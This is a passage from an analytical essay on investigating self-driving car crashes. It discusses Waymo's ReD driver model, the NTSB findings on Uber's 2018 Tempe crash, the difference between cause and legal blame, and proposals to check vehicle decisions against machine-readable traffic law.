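Waymo has since made its modelling more open. Waymo (2026) introduced ReD (Reference Driver), which it now uses to assess its own cars. Unlike NIEON, ReD can represent a driver who anticipates trouble and avoids it early. Researchers can use the code, but only under a non-commercial licence, so an insurer or a paid expert in a lawsuit may need Waymo's permission.

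The paper behind ReD is *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026). Four of its seven authors work at Waymo and the other three at Delft University of Technology. The modelled driver keeps predicting what will happen and accumulates "surprise" as events depart from its preferences, which include keeping to a desired speed, staying in its lane and leaving a safe margin. When the surprise passes a threshold, the driver looks for a new plan.

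Schumann and colleagues compared the model with human data in three situations: a car ahead brakes suddenly, an oncoming car crosses into the lane, and a car fails to give way at a junction. They set the parameters by hand to fit the first two and kept them unchanged for the third, which makes it a fair test of whether the model generalises. None of the three involves a pedestrian, let alone a child hidden by an SUV. Even if the model fits well, someone has to choose the driver's desired speed outside a school, and in Santa Monica that choice largely determines the result.

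A regulator could depend less on Waymo by choosing which changes to simulate. It could have Waymo run the original software version on the saved data, with the children removed or the starting speed lowered, and hand over every result. Such a rerun would require knowing which software version each car was running and what Waymo has changed since, and NHTSA has asked for both. Waymo would still own the simulator, so the regulator would also need evidence that the simulator reproduces the actual crash from the unaltered data.

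### From the software to the company in Tempe

The NTSB had much fuller access in the 2018 Tempe case, one of the completed inquiries in its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*. The car's log showed that Uber's software kept relabelling the woman with the bicycle and never forecast her path correctly. The investigators then asked why a wrong forecast could lead to a death, and found reasons well beyond the software.

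Uber's engineers had built in a one-second delay before emergency braking, to stop the car from braking hard for false alarms. When the software detected that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds before impact, the delay took up most of the remaining time. The car, a Volvo, had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched this off whenever its software was driving. Volvo's simulations indicated that the Volvo braking system would have prevented the crash in most of the variations tested.

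Uber relied on the human operator to catch such failures, but she was looking at her phone. The company had earlier reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. The NTSB found that Uber had assessed safety risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and done too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. It traced these failings to the company's safety culture. It also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing and noted that the pedestrian had drugs in her system and was crossing outside a crosswalk.

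A small causal model helps to separate these findings. Let F mean that the software fails to brake in time, N that the operator also fails to, and C that the crash happens:

C = F and N

Each failure passes the but-for test, since preventing either one would probably have prevented the crash. Uber's choice to delay braking contributed to F, while its poor supervision and its choice to use a smaller crew made N more likely. Repairing only the forecasts would leave the company just as exposed to the next software error. If the company only replaced the operator, the new one would still have a job that lets attention drift.

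An explanation of the planner alone covers only F, but it is still indispensable. Without the log, the NTSB could not have known that the software had detected the woman, and an investigator might have blamed the sensors or the dark road.

### Cause and blame

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. That ranking reflects a judgement about what the operator and Uber should each have done. It has no basis in the causal model, since F and N have the same role in the equation.

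The courts judged the case separately. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. US law keeps the two inquiries apart by barring NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Under the UK's Act, it is similarly not the inspectors' job to establish blame or liability. This separation is sensible because people have a reason to leave things out of an explanation they expect to be used against them.

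In Santa Monica, the girl's dash into the road and, on the figures above, the car's speed were both but-for causes of the collision. Assigning blame also requires a standard of conduct, which is lower for a nine-year-old than for a licensed driver. Koopman objects to the word "suddenly" in companies' crash accounts because it seems to shift blame to the victim. He points out that anyone who steps out from behind an SUV will appear suddenly.

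The choice of causes can shift blame in the same way. "The car braked because a child ran out" and "the car hit her because it was going too fast to stop" can both be faithful explanations of this collision, but a company would obviously prefer the first. An investigator should therefore ask for the full list of causes, and for what would have happened if each had been different, before anyone shortens the list to one sentence.

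Legislators have yet to decide some questions of blame. *Regulating driving automation in the EU* argues that EU lawmakers have concentrated on technical standards and neglected criminal law, and it proposes a way to allocate criminal liability when a self-driving car causes serious harm. Simmons & Simmons' *Autonomous vehicles* describes Europe's national rules as a patchwork, so the same crash could raise different legal questions in different countries.

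### Checking decisions against written law

Some companies propose to explain decisions by the traffic code instead of by reconstructing their causes. Larkin (2026), in *Explainable Knowledge-Based AI Could Unlock the Next Era of Autonomous Driving*, presents a system from Ignite, a software venture of the car-parts supplier FORVIA HELLA, and Oxford Semantic Technologies, which belongs to Samsung. It turns traffic laws into rules that a computer can apply, and continuously checks the car's behaviour against them. At the junction, such a rule might be:

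if the signal is red and the car has not crossed the stop line, the car must stop

A rule-based program derives a conclusion from facts such as "the signal is red" and "the car is before the line". The same facts always give the same answer, and an inspector can read each step. This is attractive to a regulator who wants to know whether a fleet obeys the law. Different countries could have different rule sets, and a change in the law would mean editing a rule instead of retraining a network.

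The planner that copies the car ahead would get the same proof at a red light as one that obeys the signal. The proof shows that the stop was justified, but not why the car stopped, so Larkin's article goes too far in describing the result as evidence of why a car made every decision. The rule would affect what the car does only if the program could reject a planned path, as in Jain and colleagues' fact check, and even then the conclusion would be only as reliable as the facts.

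The article also overstates the demand for such a system. It says manufacturers must show that every decision is logical, traceable and lawful, but the European rules mostly require them to show that the car behaves well in tests and keeps certain records. Its tone is promotional, and both companies stand to gain if regulators come to expect this kind of proof.

The Santa Monica case would be hard for the method to handle. A program could confirm that 17 mph was below the 25 mph limit, but "appropriate caution" near a school has no numerical definition. To make it machine-readable, someone would have to decide what speed is acceptable with so many children so close to the road. Writing that rule would at least make the choice public, so that parents, companies and regulators could argue about it before a crash.
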